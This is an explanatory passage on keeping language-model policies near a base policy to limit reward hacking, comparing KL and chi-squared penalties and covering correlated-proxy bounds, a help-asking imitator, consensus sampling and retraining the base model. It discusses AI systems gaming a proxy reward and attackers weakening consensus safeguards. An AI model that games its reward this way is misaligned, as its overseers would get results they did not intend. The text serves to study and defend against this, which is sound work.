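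If the KL from the base policy is finite, anything the base policy never does stays impossible, and the rare-event bound still limits the probability of rare outcomes. This is the main argument for using KL, and it holds at every step of a long run. A language model gives every token some probability, so the protection comes entirely from the bound.

Russo proved that a bound on chi-squared divergence limits the probability of rare events more tightly than a bound on KL does. But chi-squared divergence grows multiplicatively across the steps of a trajectory, so many harmless changes of style can make it very large.

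Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, avoid this by applying chi-squared to the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits, averaged over time. They assume that the proxy reward has a correlation r with the true reward on what the base policy visits. Measuring each gain in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared) ).

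With r = 0.6, a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.33. If the proxy gain is below 0.8, the formula doesn't guarantee any increase.

One argument for measuring visited states uses a simulated diabetes patient. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each dose stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The penalty on actions failed because it was an average per step. The KL divergence between the states the two policies visit can't exceed the KL divergence between their whole trajectories, so a tight limit on total KL would also have prevented the drift.

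In this simulation, the usual KL penalty on actions gave a true reward of −73.4 thousand, slightly below the base policy's −72.6 thousand. A chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions gave −47.6 thousand, and training on the true reward gave −43.4 thousand. For a single-turn chatbot, penalizing visited states is the same as penalizing actions, so only the choice of divergence matters. Chi-squared scored slightly higher than KL in that setting, at 16.94 against 16.81. Laidlaw and colleagues' method also needs a second network, trained alongside the policy, to estimate the divergence.

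Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider its worst-case guarantee weak. They instead train the policy against the worst reward function that fits the assumed correlation, which gave better worst-case results in their tests. Neither guarantee covers states that the base policy never visits, because a correlation measured on visited states doesn't constrain the reward elsewhere.

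### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues would keep KL and change the imitator. They start from the pessimistic imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which keeps the hypotheses with the most weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose one hypothesis gives left 70% and right 30%, and another gives each 50%. The imitator then goes left with probability 50%, goes right with probability 30%, and asks the demonstrator in the remaining 20% of cases.

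If the imitator keeps the true description of the demonstrator among its hypotheses, it never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. The KL from the imitator is therefore at least as large as the KL from the demonstrator, so a budget measured from the imitator also holds for the demonstrator. In the red-button example, the hypothesis that the demonstrator never presses the button gives pressing a probability of zero, so pressing would take infinite KL and no budget would allow it.

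The imitator's questions become rarer over time because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. For example, the probability at step t could be 1/√t, which gives about 2,000 questions in a million steps. In a toy problem with about half a million hypotheses, the imitator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients. It asked roughly 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

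Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a real language model. Several separately trained models could approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover every relevant hypothesis. The imitator also limits what an agent can achieve. A reader of their summary on the forum LessWrong objected that people can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if it involves steps that nobody would have taken. Cohen and colleagues promise only "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

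*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that can run today. It draws a response from one of several models and tends to accept it only if enough of the others would also have been likely to write it. After R rejections, it abstains. If s of the models are safe, the probability of an unsafe response is at most R times the average risk of those s models. With R = 10 and an average risk of one in a million, the bound is one in 100,000. Using the method doesn't require knowing which models are safe or what counts as unsafe.

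The method's main weakness is that it may abstain most of the time, because even harmless language models may rarely agree on long responses. Its guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that an attacker who controls the unsafe models sharply weakens the protection.

All such methods work only if something sensible happens when the agent declines to act. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that asks a mentor whenever its situation is unlike those it has asked about before, and that avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, notes that mentors can be expensive or impractical, and studies an agent that abstains instead. If every situation is very different from its experience, such an agent has no safe way to find out when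 acting would help.

### A better base policy

Changing the base policy's training data can increase the KL needed to produce a behaviour. Wang and colleagues retrained a model after replacing the word "okay" with "chicken" in part of its training data. The probability of "Okay" after the opening punctuation fell from 0.15 to about 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the KL of always writing it there rose from 1.9 to 14.5 nats.

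But when the researchers supplied "Okay" themselves, the model still reasoned its way to good answers, and "Chicken" now had the same effect. Removing one route to a behaviour can therefore leave the behaviour intact and open another route. The effect of "Okay" disappeared only when they also edited the data so that questions followed the word. Accuracy with that opening then fell to 0.2%.

Qi and colleagues similarly trained a model to recover after a bad start, using examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal. This training made the model differ from its base model at later tokens too, and often made it more robust to attack. If such a model then serves as the base policy for further training, a harmful answer uses KL throughout, not only at its opening. For example, if the base policy returns to refusing with probability one half at each sentence, continuing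 a harmful answer for twenty sentences adds 13.9 nats.
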